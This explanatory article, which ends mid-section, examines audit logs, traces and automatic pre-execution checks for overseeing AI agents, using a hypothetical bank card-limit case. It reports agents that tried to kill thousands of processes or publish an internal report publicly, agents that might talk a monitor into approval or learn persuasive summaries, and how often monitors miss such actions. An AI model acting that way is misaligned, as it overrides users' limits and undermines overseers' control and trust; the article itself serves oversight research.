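# Audit logs and anomaly detection in place of real-time transparency for AI agents

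## What an AI agent does and what can be recorded about it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment services. It can take hundreds of steps, often faster than a person can follow. One way to oversee an agent is real-time transparency, in which a person sees each step and the reasons for it as it happens. Another is to keep a log, a time-stamped record of what the agent did, and examine it afterwards. A log soon holds more than anyone can read, so this approach also relies on anomaly detection, which automatically compares the agent's behaviour with an expected pattern and flags departures from it.

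The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes agents in a report as language models connected to databases, memory, operating systems and other tools. Organisations already use them to write code, assemble research reports and plan travel. Some also use them in customer service, where an agent may consult several customer-management systems to check whether a complaint is valid.

### The agent loop

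The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It predicts a probability distribution for the next token (a word or part of a word), draws a token at random from that distribution, adds it to its input and repeats (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*). This input is called the context. The agent acts through tool calling, in which the model writes the name of a tool and the details of a request in a prescribed format. An ordinary program executes the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

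Gunsilius and colleagues note that people now largely reserve "agent" for systems in which the model itself chooses the actions and their order. A workflow is a system in which a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance. The difference matters for record-keeping because an agent's path is not set until the agent takes it, whereas anyone can read a workflow's possible paths from its code.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message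 instead. That message may be only one line about an added file, even when the main results of the work are changes on the user's machine.

The program that runs this loop is the harness. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on using the same agent skills with different models and harnesses, places it between the model and the outside world, where it registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the history goes into the context. Every request and result passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to write a log. The model's reasoning is harder to capture. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, OpenAI's servers return the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that only the servers can decrypt. A company that builds its agent on such a service can store both but read only the summary.

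The context also has a maximum size. Once a conversation in Codex passes a threshold, the software replaces the history with a shorter list of items, and the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for the same overflow after each tool result. A log therefore has to capture each step as it occurs, because the context at the end of a long run may no longer contain the whole of it. (A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the request to the last action.)

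Rerunning an agent cannot replace a record of the original run, because the model draws tokens at random and the same context can lead to different outputs. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, adds that a delayed reply from an outside service can be enough to change what an agent does. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun coding agents many times to estimate how often the agents pick a given statistical analysis, but such estimates do not show what happened in the particular run that someone is complaining about.

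Many agents also hand work to other agents. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* gives the model tools to start, wait for and terminate other agents. The AEPD describes several arrangements, including a central agent that plans while others execute, and a chain of agents that work one after another. Each agent may have different tools and a different degree of autonomy. Because each agent also runs its own loop, their log entries are of limited use until they are linked. Entries linked to show which step started which form a trace.

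### A request to raise a card limit

A hypothetical case shows what there is to record. A customer asks her bank to raise the limit on her credit card from €2,000 to €5,000, and the bank's agent handles the request:

1. The agent reads her file in the bank's customer database.
2. It obtains a credit score from an outside credit service.
3. It hands the affordability check to a second agent.
4. The second agent meets an error at its usual data source and retries with another.
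5. The first agent refuses the request.
6. It emails the customer.

Some people the ICO consulted expected agents to arrive more slowly in finance, law and medicine, where errors could bring legal liability. Setting a card limit is a small decision by the standards of those fields, but it affects an identifiable person and depends on data from several sources.

The customer sees only the email, not the query about her that the bank sent to another company. The AEPD treats such queries as partial outputs because they can carry personal data out of the organisation without the user, or even the organisation, noticing. The customer also does not see the retry, which may have decided her case. The AEPD describes how errors compound when an agent receives incomplete data, processes them as complete, draws a wrong inference and then carries out the wrong task. If the second data source lacked part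 of her income, the affordability check would still return a figure, and the email would read the same.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what an after-the-fact check of an agent requires, reports that existing records often omit or only faintly represent error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. A log of the card-limit run could accurately record the file, the score, the refusal and the email, and still omit the event that matters most.

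### Before, during and after the run

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the timing of an explanation by comparing the time someone receives it (t<sub>E</sub>) with the time of the event it explains (t<sub>X</sub>). The explanation comes before the event if t<sub>E</sub> < t<sub>X</sub>, during it if t<sub>E</sub> = t<sub>X</sub>, and after it if t<sub>E</sub> > t<sub>X</sub>. The timing therefore depends on which event is chosen. If a bank employee receives an explanation of the credit score during the affordability check, it comes after the score but during the run. For overseeing agents, the useful event to choose is the whole run.

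Before the run, the bank can disclose which data the agent may read, which tools it has and the rules for a higher limit. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on autonomous business processes, says that explanations at this stage serve to validate a model or justify its decisions before it is used. Such disclosure is limited because, as Nian and colleagues note, code and configuration can be inspected but realised behaviour cannot. Nobody can know in advance, for example, that a data source will fail during this customer's request.

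During the run, a person can still intervene. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes two situations. In one, a human makes the decision and has only a short time beforehand to take in an explanation of the system's output, as a doctor does before a diagnosis. In the other, the system decides and a human watches. The AEPD's scale of autonomy covers a similar range: the agent proposes and the human operates; the two collaborate; the agent operates and the human approves; the agent operates and the human observes. The bank's agent belongs in the last category because it refuses the request without asking anyone. An employee who watches it benefits from a live explanation only if there is time to read it and a way to stop the refusal before the email is sent. Even then, the employee can see only what happens in the bank's own system, not how the credit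 service calculates its score.

After the run, there is less time pressure, and *XABPs* lists the purposes of an explanation as auditing, debugging and helping people understand the outcome. An investigator can bring together evidence from the bank, the credit service and the second agent's data sources but, as Nian and colleagues stress, cannot recreate evidence that no system captured. They conclude that no single point in time is enough for an audit. Theirs is a position paper, but this part of the argument needs little empirical support. Later transparency postpones reading the records, but it still depends on making them during the run.

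### The bank, the customer and the auditor

Different people want to know different things about an agent's run. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) therefore argues that designers should start from each group's goals when deciding what a system should disclose. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), IEEE 7001, a technical standard for autonomous systems, likewise defines testable levels of transparency separately for five stakeholder groups. A system may therefore meet a high level for one group and a low level for another. The groups that matter most for agent logs are the operator, the person affected, and the auditor or regulator.

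The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, here the bank. Its staff want to know which data source failed, how often that happens, whether the replacement was good enough and whether the fault lay with the first agent, the second agent or a supplier. They also need facts from outside the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank has to establish which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time, who had approved the model's release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

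The customer wants to know why the bank refused, what information about her it relied on, whether that information was correct and how she can challenge the result. Her most pointed question might be whether she would have received the higher limit if the first data source had worked. She could not find usable answers to these questions in a raw trace of two agents and a dozen tool calls.

An auditor or regulator has to reach a verdict that others will accept. Nian and colleagues reduce the task to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In the card-limit case, the auditor would ask whether the bank's rules permitted the second data source and whether a person should have approved its use. Responsibility probably runs from the bank's instructions through the first agent to the second and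 on to the supplier of the data. The auditor also has a reason to doubt the record, because the bank keeps it and has an interest in what it contains. The bank's engineers and the customer may not think of this.

### Log, audit trail, monitoring and explanation

Four terms recur in discussions of these needs, and writers often use them loosely. The broadest is a log, which is any set of stored, time-stamped entries that a system writes about its own events. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents that automatically produce detailed records of their activities, which is an advantage over human representatives. It also warns that agents operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and that their inner workings remain opaque.

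An audit trail is a log complete and trustworthy enough for someone else to reconstruct and check what happened. Ojewale and colleagues require it to be chronological and tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. They also want it to link technical events with human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. Developers' logs usually lack those decisions, and published descriptions of a model capture only one moment. Their proposal follows a model through training, release and operation, but Nian and colleagues object that it does not cover the tool calls, handoffs and retries of a working agent. In the card-limit case, the trail would need to record both the approval of the agent's release and the error during the affordability check.

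Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which means that someone can determine whether a system complied with the rules and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of doing it. Storing logs does not guarantee auditability, so a bank may have millions of log entries for a system that nobody can audit.

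Monitoring means observing behaviour in order to act on it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures, along with identifiers that tell people when they are dealing with an agent. Monitoring and logging can use the same data. A monitor might alert an employee to the failed data source within seconds, while the log keeps a record of the failure that staff can check if someone complains months later.

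An explanation gives the reasons for an outcome. *Visibility into AI Agents* distinguishes explainability, meaning whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output, from visibility and transparency. The entries for the card-limit run may show that a low credit score arrived before the refusal, but their order does not establish that the score caused it. The ICO expects that finding the reasoning behind an agent's actions may take an intensive investigation of logs and error conditions, so people usually have to work out an explanation from a log.

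### The GDPR

The customer's claim to information comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which protects people when their personal data are processed. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the regulation calls the data subject. Processing covers almost anything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, using and erasing them. In October 2026 the governments of the member states agreed a position on amending the regulation, which would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The controller is the person or body that determines the purposes and means of the processing. In the card-limit case the customer is the data subject and the bank is the controller, because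 the bank chose to assess her request and chose an agent to do it. The agent has no such role. The AEPD regards agents as a means of processing, and suggests analysing an agent that books business trips much as one would an office assistant or a travel agency doing the same work. The bank therefore has the duties to inform the customer, and these cover her file, her score, the email and the log entries about her, which are also personal data.

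## Why a later record is proposed in place of live explanation

Five arguments support relying on a log instead of a live explanation. Agents do too much too quickly for people to follow, people stop reading what they approve, waiting for their approval is slow and costly, nobody can describe an agent's steps in advance, and a live view can expose confidential information. Most of these are arguments against having a person follow every step. They are much weaker against automatic checks during the run, and some also apply to reading a log.

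### The reviewing load

Suppose that the bank's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and takes 40 steps on each, and that an employee needs 15 seconds to read and judge a step. The daily load is then

2,000 × 40 × 15 seconds = 1,200,000 seconds ≈ 333 hours,

or about 42 eight-hour shifts. These figures are assumptions, but the load is proportional to each of them, so halving the reading time still leaves 21 shifts. Fifteen seconds is also very little for someone who has to decide whether an unfamiliar data source was good enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, point out that a reviewer must also keep track of the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other components, all of which arrive faster than a person can take them in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each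 action in a long task "impossible by construction". For similar reasons *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, expects real-time monitoring to be largely automatic.

Someone who read every log entry the next morning would need the same 333 hours. A log saves time only if staff read part of it. Reading 1% of the runs, or 20 runs, would take 3 hours 20 minutes. But the bank could also check selectively while the agent is working. An employee who checked only the final decision on each request, again at 15 seconds each, would need 8 hours 20 minutes, or about one shift. There are therefore too many steps to show a person all of them, but this does not determine whether the person should check before or after an action takes effect.

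The amount of review also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of requests and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 requests a day, that would be 784 reviews for the first and 592 for the second.

### People who approve without reading

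Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. The best evidence on how people respond comes from coding agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, which originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system).

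Experienced users still pay attention, but they seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an outside summary of another Anthropic study, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

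A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the model allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Fatigue seems to have contributed, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

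The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. The 13.6% may therefore understate how carefully people protect their own work. These concerns cast less doubt on the decline over a session. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

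Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Permission requests create a similar imbalance, since approving takes one click and refusing well may take an investigation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request. In the model, a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. The paper did not test this result on human reviewers.

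All this supports replacing step-by-step human approval, but it does not show that people do better with a finished record, and two studies suggest they may not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. An obvious failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though this comparison rests on few cases. Participants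 were judging completed code, much as an investigator would judge the result of a run.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first study, participants found the step-by-step trace long and repetitive. When the task was to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another case, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small, but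 the results give little reason to expect that people will pay closer attention just because they read the record after the run instead of during it. For that, a later review has to give them fewer things to read and more time for each.

### Delay and cost

If the bank's agent waited for an employee at every step, 40 pauses of 15 seconds would add 10 minutes to each request, even if an employee were always free. Long waits defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of the automatic mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. Those who chose the mode may have differed in other ways, so it may not account for the whole difference.

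An automatic check takes far less time than a review by a person. Nian and colleagues found that Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they take effect, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about a third of a second over 40 steps. The language model typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers assembled, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Delay is thus a good reason not to wait for a person at every step, but hardly a reason to give up control during the run. Logs have drawbacks too, because more detailed ones take more resources to keep and more expertise to analyse.

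### Steps that nobody can list in advance

An agent that has ten tools and takes 40 steps can call those tools in 10<sup>40</sup> different sequences, and it can also vary the requests it sends to each one. No description written beforehand can cover every possibility. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers deliberately build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and that testing such behaviour thoroughly costs more than most organisations can afford. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that users change what an agent can do after its release by connecting it to new tools or giving it new instructions.

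If testing cannot anticipate an agent's failures, supporters of logging can conclude that one has to learn what the agent did from a record. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from the same premise that someone has to assess the agent's actions while it is running. The premise supports both conclusions because it shows only that a description in advance is not enough. Such descriptions can still be useful. The bank can disclose the agent's permissions in advance, and the GDPR requires it to tell customers certain things at the outset, regardless of what it records later.

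### Confidentiality and security

A live view of the card-limit run would show the customer's finances to every employee who watched. If the customer watched, she would see the credit service's replies and the bank's internal thresholds, and a fraudster with the same view could learn what to change in the next application. With a log, the bank can decide later who sees what. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests limiting the detail a reader receives, which can range from summary statistics to records that identify individuals. It also suggests limiting the number of records, for example by releasing particular ones only when someone gives a compelling reason.

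Yet a stored record creates a confidentiality risk that a live check can avoid. The same paper compares such a check to a messaging service that can filter out harmful messages without keeping a copy of anyone's chats. Some cloud providers already offered selected business customers language models without logging, on condition that the provider monitored for abuse in real time. A company worried about its trade secrets may therefore have reason to prefer a live check to a log.

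A stronger security argument, specific to live explanations, is that the agent writes them. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automatic check reads, so that the agent cannot get an action approved by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, the check performed worse when those messages and the results of tool calls were added. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower version of the same problem, in which an agent trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. A log can contain the same persuasive text, but the software around the model records the tool calls, so those entries are less open to the agent's influence.

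### Monitoring, logging and design from the start

The main proposals for overseeing agents treat logs as only a partial substitute for live explanation. *Visibility into AI Agents* combines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier can show which agent sent a request and who is responsible for it. If the bank's query carried an identifier, the credit service could refuse agents that did not meet its security standards. Real-time monitoring requires immediate decisions, so it suits breaches of clear rules, such as the use of a forbidden tool, a leak of sensitive data or a request above a set limit. It can also pause an unusual transaction until the user confirms it.

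Activity logs can reveal harms that become visible only after many runs. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job applicants. The record of its decisions may reveal a bias even if no single decision looks wrong. Logs can also reveal new kinds of behaviour for the real-time monitor to detect. The paper recommends more research on all three measures before anyone adopts them.

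In January 2026 the ICO published what it called its early thoughts on agents. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal website, the ICO suggests that organisations may need a standalone system that monitors logs, interprets them and intervenes if necessary. Such a system has to read the log while the agent is still working in order to intervene, so the ICO's suggestion replaces the human observer with software but keeps oversight during the run. The ICO also lists agents that nobody can monitor or stop as an example of poor implementation.

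Others want transparency throughout the life of an agent. William Malcolm, an ICO executive, is quoted in Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* as saying that developers and adopting organisations must ensure it is "built in from the start". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that their oversight began when they configured the agent and planned the work, and continued as they verified the results. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers should build in points at which the agent has to stop for verification, and that organisations using agents should train reviewers, rotate them and give them breaks. They consider richer audit logs necessary but not sufficient, since a tired reviewer will not use them well.

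### Acts that a record cannot undo

The main objection to relying on a log is that it cannot reverse what it records. In the card-limit case, the bank can raise the limit a week after refusing, but it cannot take back the query it sent to the credit service. Other actions can do more damage. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and to delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automatic check stopped both. Had they succeeded, a log could have recorded both events in full, but it could not have restored the lost work or made the report secret again.

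A common answer is to use a pre-execution check for a few serious actions and a log for everything else. The check allows an action, blocks it or asks a person before the action takes effect. In Anthropic's description of Claude Code, tools that only read information need no further check. Edits inside the user's project don't either, because the user can review them later through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of files. An automatic check examines the rest, including shell commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

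*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar division by stakes, in which a person decides cases that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. This makes the load manageable. If one in 50 of the bank's requests needs a human decision and the employee spends five minutes on each, the 40 decisions take 3 hours 20 minutes a day. Reading 1% of the runs at 15 seconds a step takes the same time, but here the employee has 20 times as long for each action.

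The combination still has weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses staff examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic continues to advise people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

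The bank must also know in advance which actions are serious. A check for irreversible actions would probably let through the second agent's switch to another data source, because the switch does not delete anything or spend money. But the switch may have determined the outcome of the customer's request, and only a record would show this.

### What each stage can and cannot catch

Nian and colleagues argue for working at all three stages, before, during and after a run, and give the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. Inspecting the code before the run could have shown that the email tool kept no structured log and that the query for customer records had no approval step, but not that this email would leak anything. A check during the run could have held the email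 back and recorded the decision, though such a check covers only actions that pass through the system it controls. An investigator could afterwards use such a record to reconstruct the run and decide whether the email broke the data-handling policy, but without one would have to work from incomplete evidence.

A check during the run also provides evidence for the later audit. This is part of the researchers' reply to people who think blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing. A blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from. The argument is persuasive, but the supporting experiments use the researchers' own tools and test each stage separately. The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit that combines the stages.

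*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping group, measured how well failures can be detected before, during and after a run. It tested 72 methods on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. Before a run, a method received only the configuration and had to identify tools or permissions that the agent did not need. During a run, it received the first part of the trace and had to predict failure. Afterwards, it received the whole trace and had to determine whether the run had failed or, for runs known to have failed, which step was decisive.

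The benchmark's two main measures are F1 and ROC-AUC. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are real problems, with recall (R), the share of real problems that the method flags, as 2PR/(P + R). ROC-AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores about 0.5.

| Stage and task | Measure | Simple baseline | Leading result |
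|---|---|---|---|
| Before: find unnecessary permissions | F1 | 0.601 (flag everything) | 0.695 |
| After: detect failed software runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 (random) | 0.828 |
| After: detect failed customer-service runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 (random) | 0.665 |
| After: name the decisive step | Share correct | 11.9% (random) | 45.2% |

The rows do not show that one stage is better than another, because the questions, data and measures differ. Some scores also reflect how the researchers built the data. In one of the six sources of configurations, the tool the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item scored a perfect 1.

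Comparing partial and complete traces is more direct, since the runs and the measure stay the same. On the software runs, one method scored 0.742 with the first quarter of the trace and 0.804 with all of it. The first score is weak evidence of useful early warning, because failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter. The length of the first quarter is therefore a clue to the outcome, but a live monitor could not use it, since no one can tell where the first quarter ends until the run is over. A method that used only length scored 0.794 at the same point. On the customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete trace.

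Finding the cause of a failure was also difficult. Zhao and colleagues asked eleven language models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs. The best, GPT-5.5, was right in 45.2% of them. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50%. An investigator who waits until a run ends has all the recorded evidence, but even then the leading models miss the decisive mistake about half the time.

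## What an agent log contains and what it leaves out

The traces in those tests at least contained the decisive mistake, but a deployed agent's log may not, because developers choose which events to log and which details to record.

### From an event to a trace

An event, such as the second agent's request for the customer's income, triggers a log entry. Code in the harness, called instrumentation, records the time and details of the request, then adds the result or error when the reply arrives. This code is often a wrapper around the function that calls the tool. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes the entries as semi-structured. The instrumentation fixes some parts in advance, such as the event type and model name, but the questions, documents and messages are free text that differs from run to run.

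The code also gives each entry an identifier for the whole run, one for the entry itself, and one for its parent, the step that started it. When the first agent hands over the affordability check, it has to send the run and entry identifiers with the task. The second agent's harness copies them into its own entries, so software can later assemble all the entries into a tree. Without them, the second agent's work looks like a separate run.

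A complete trace of the card-limit run could look like this, with A for the bank's first agent and B for the second:

| Step | Time | Acting agent | On whose authority | Model version | Input | Tool arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | A | Card-limit policy | M-4.1 | Request for €5,000 | Customer number | Customer file | Not required |
| 2 | 10:02:04 | A | Card-limit policy | M-4.1 | Customer file | Name, date of birth | Credit score | Not required |
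| 3 | 10:02:07 | A | Card-limit policy | M-4.1 | File and score | Start B, check affordability | Not affordable | Not required |
| 4a | 10:02:09 | B | Agent A | N-2.0 | Task from A | Source 1, income | Error: no reply | Not required |
| 4b | 10:02:39 | B | Agent A | N-2.0 | Error message | Source 2, income | €1,900 a month | None |
| 5 | 10:02:46 | A | Card-limit policy | M-4.1 | Score and B's result | Refuse increase | Refusal saved | Not required |
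| 6 | 10:02:48 | A | Card-limit policy | M-4.1 | Refusal | Email to customer | Sent | Not required |

Step 3 is the parent of steps 4a and 4b. Its entry stays open until B reports back, so it includes B's conclusion. The authority column gives the source of an agent's permission to act, which may be a policy or another agent. Approval means a person's consent to one specific action. At step 4b, "None" means the bank's rules required approval and nobody gave it.

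### The OpenTelemetry format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. It uses the word span for an entry about an operation with a beginning and an end. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to operations and to the fields in each span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the work of an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to models and tools. The columns of the card-limit trace correspond to the April 2026 version as follows:

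| Column | OpenTelemetry field | When software should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span | Always |
| Acting agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
| Model version | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | When available |
| Input | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Only if the user opts in |
| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the user opts in |
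| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the user opts in |
| Result, if the call failed | `error.type` | Always |
| On whose authority | No field | |
| Approval | No field | |

There are two model fields because a company may request a model by a general name and receive an answer from a particular version. The span for a tool call has no field for the agent or the model, so a reader has to follow the link to the parent span to learn who made the call. If that link is broken, the reader can't determine from it who made the call or the order of events.

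The two empty rows matter most to an auditor. TinyFish comments that the agent fields identify the software that ran, which a developer needs to trace a failure, but not who authorised the agent or under what constraints. Wang and colleagues treat permission information as a criterion separate from the agent's identity when they compare logging methods. The bank can add its own fields for authority and approval, but other companies' tools would not be able to interpret them.

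A log may also lack the opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation developers not to capture instructions, messages and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. With these defaults, steps 4a and 4b would both appear as calls to an income-lookup tool, the first with an error code, but neither entry would show which source B queried or what income figure it received. If the bank's developers classified the lookup as a retrieval, a separate field could identify the source. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and keeping only a reference in the span. The GDPR also limits what the bank may keep.

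### Three places to record

Developers can record a run inside the agent's software, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the tools themselves.

Recording inside the agent's software provides the most context, because the harness has access to the model's instructions and can register that step 4b was a retry and that A had handed over the task. But it records only what developers have instrumented, and OpenTelemetry encourages them to add code by hand for any tool that automatic instrumentation does not cover. The harness can also miss what happens within a call. If an agent runs a script that opens 50 files, the log may contain a single command. *AgentSpy* (2026), a framework for monitoring agents, addresses this by running the agent in an isolated environment that records each action at the system level. Such a record could list the 50 files, but it would not show why the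 agent needed them.

A gateway is a server that passes on an agent's calls to models and tools. One gateway can serve many agents, so a company can see their calls without instrumenting each agent. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, a gateway can record which model the agent requested, which it received, how long the call took and whether it failed. It does not record planning and tool use inside the agent's own software, or any call that takes another route. In the card-limit run, a gateway would record two income queries, but its records might not show that one replaced the other. Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, records each call's full arguments, output and policy decision, but Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only the immediate caller, not the whole chain of agents and people behind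 the call.

A record kept by the tool is the closest to the effect of the agent's action. The credit service can establish which query it received and what it returned, even if the bank's logging failed. However, its record may identify only the bank's account, not the individual agent, and doesn't include the later refusal. To reconstruct the run from such records alone, an investigator would have to collect them from the customer database, the credit service, both income sources and the email system.

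The three kinds of record are most useful together. If the harness logged one income query but the two sources received one each, comparing the records would reveal the retry missing from the harness log. Keeping all three takes more storage and creates more copies of the customer's data.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues turn the auditor's five questions into five conditions that a record has to meet:

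1. Action recoverability: the record contains every action that matters under the rules, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
2. Lifecycle coverage: it covers every phase of the run, including retries, approvals and handoffs.
3. Policy checkability: it contains the information needed to decide whether the agent followed each rule.
4. Responsibility attribution: it connects each action to the chain of agents and people behind it.
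5. Evidence integrity: nobody can alter it unnoticed, for instance because a hash chain ties each entry to the one before.

A log can record an agent's actions accurately and still omit what an auditor needs to interpret them. In one version of the researchers' customer-email example, the log shows the query and the email but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor reading this log cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the check.

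The first condition has two measures. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each action that does appear:

ACR = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions

RF = average of (necessary fields in the record ÷ necessary fields), over the relevant actions with an entry

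Suppose that all seven steps of the card-limit run are tool calls, and that reconstructing each one requires its time, tool, arguments and result. A log that follows OpenTelemetry's default settings has an entry for all seven, so ACR = 7/7 = 1. Six of the entries contain only the time and the tool. The entry for step 4a also has the error, which is its result. Fidelity is therefore

RF = (6 × 2/4 + 3/4) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.54.

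The log covers every action but has little more than half of the information needed to reconstruct them.

Lifecycle coverage also has two measures, the share of phases that the record shows and the amount of activity in the phases it misses. The second is needed because a log that shows nine phases out of ten scores 0.9 on the first, whether the missing phase contained one step or a thousand. For responsibility, the researchers measure the share of actions whose whole chain can be recovered. If the entries for steps 4a and 4b lost their link to step 3, that share would fall to 5/7. The log would still show that B had queried both sources, but not for whom.

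### Deleting the retry and the approval

Suppose the bank requires a credit officer to approve any switch to another data source after an error. The complete trace shows that the agent broke this rule, because it records an error at step 4a, a different source at step 4b and no approval.

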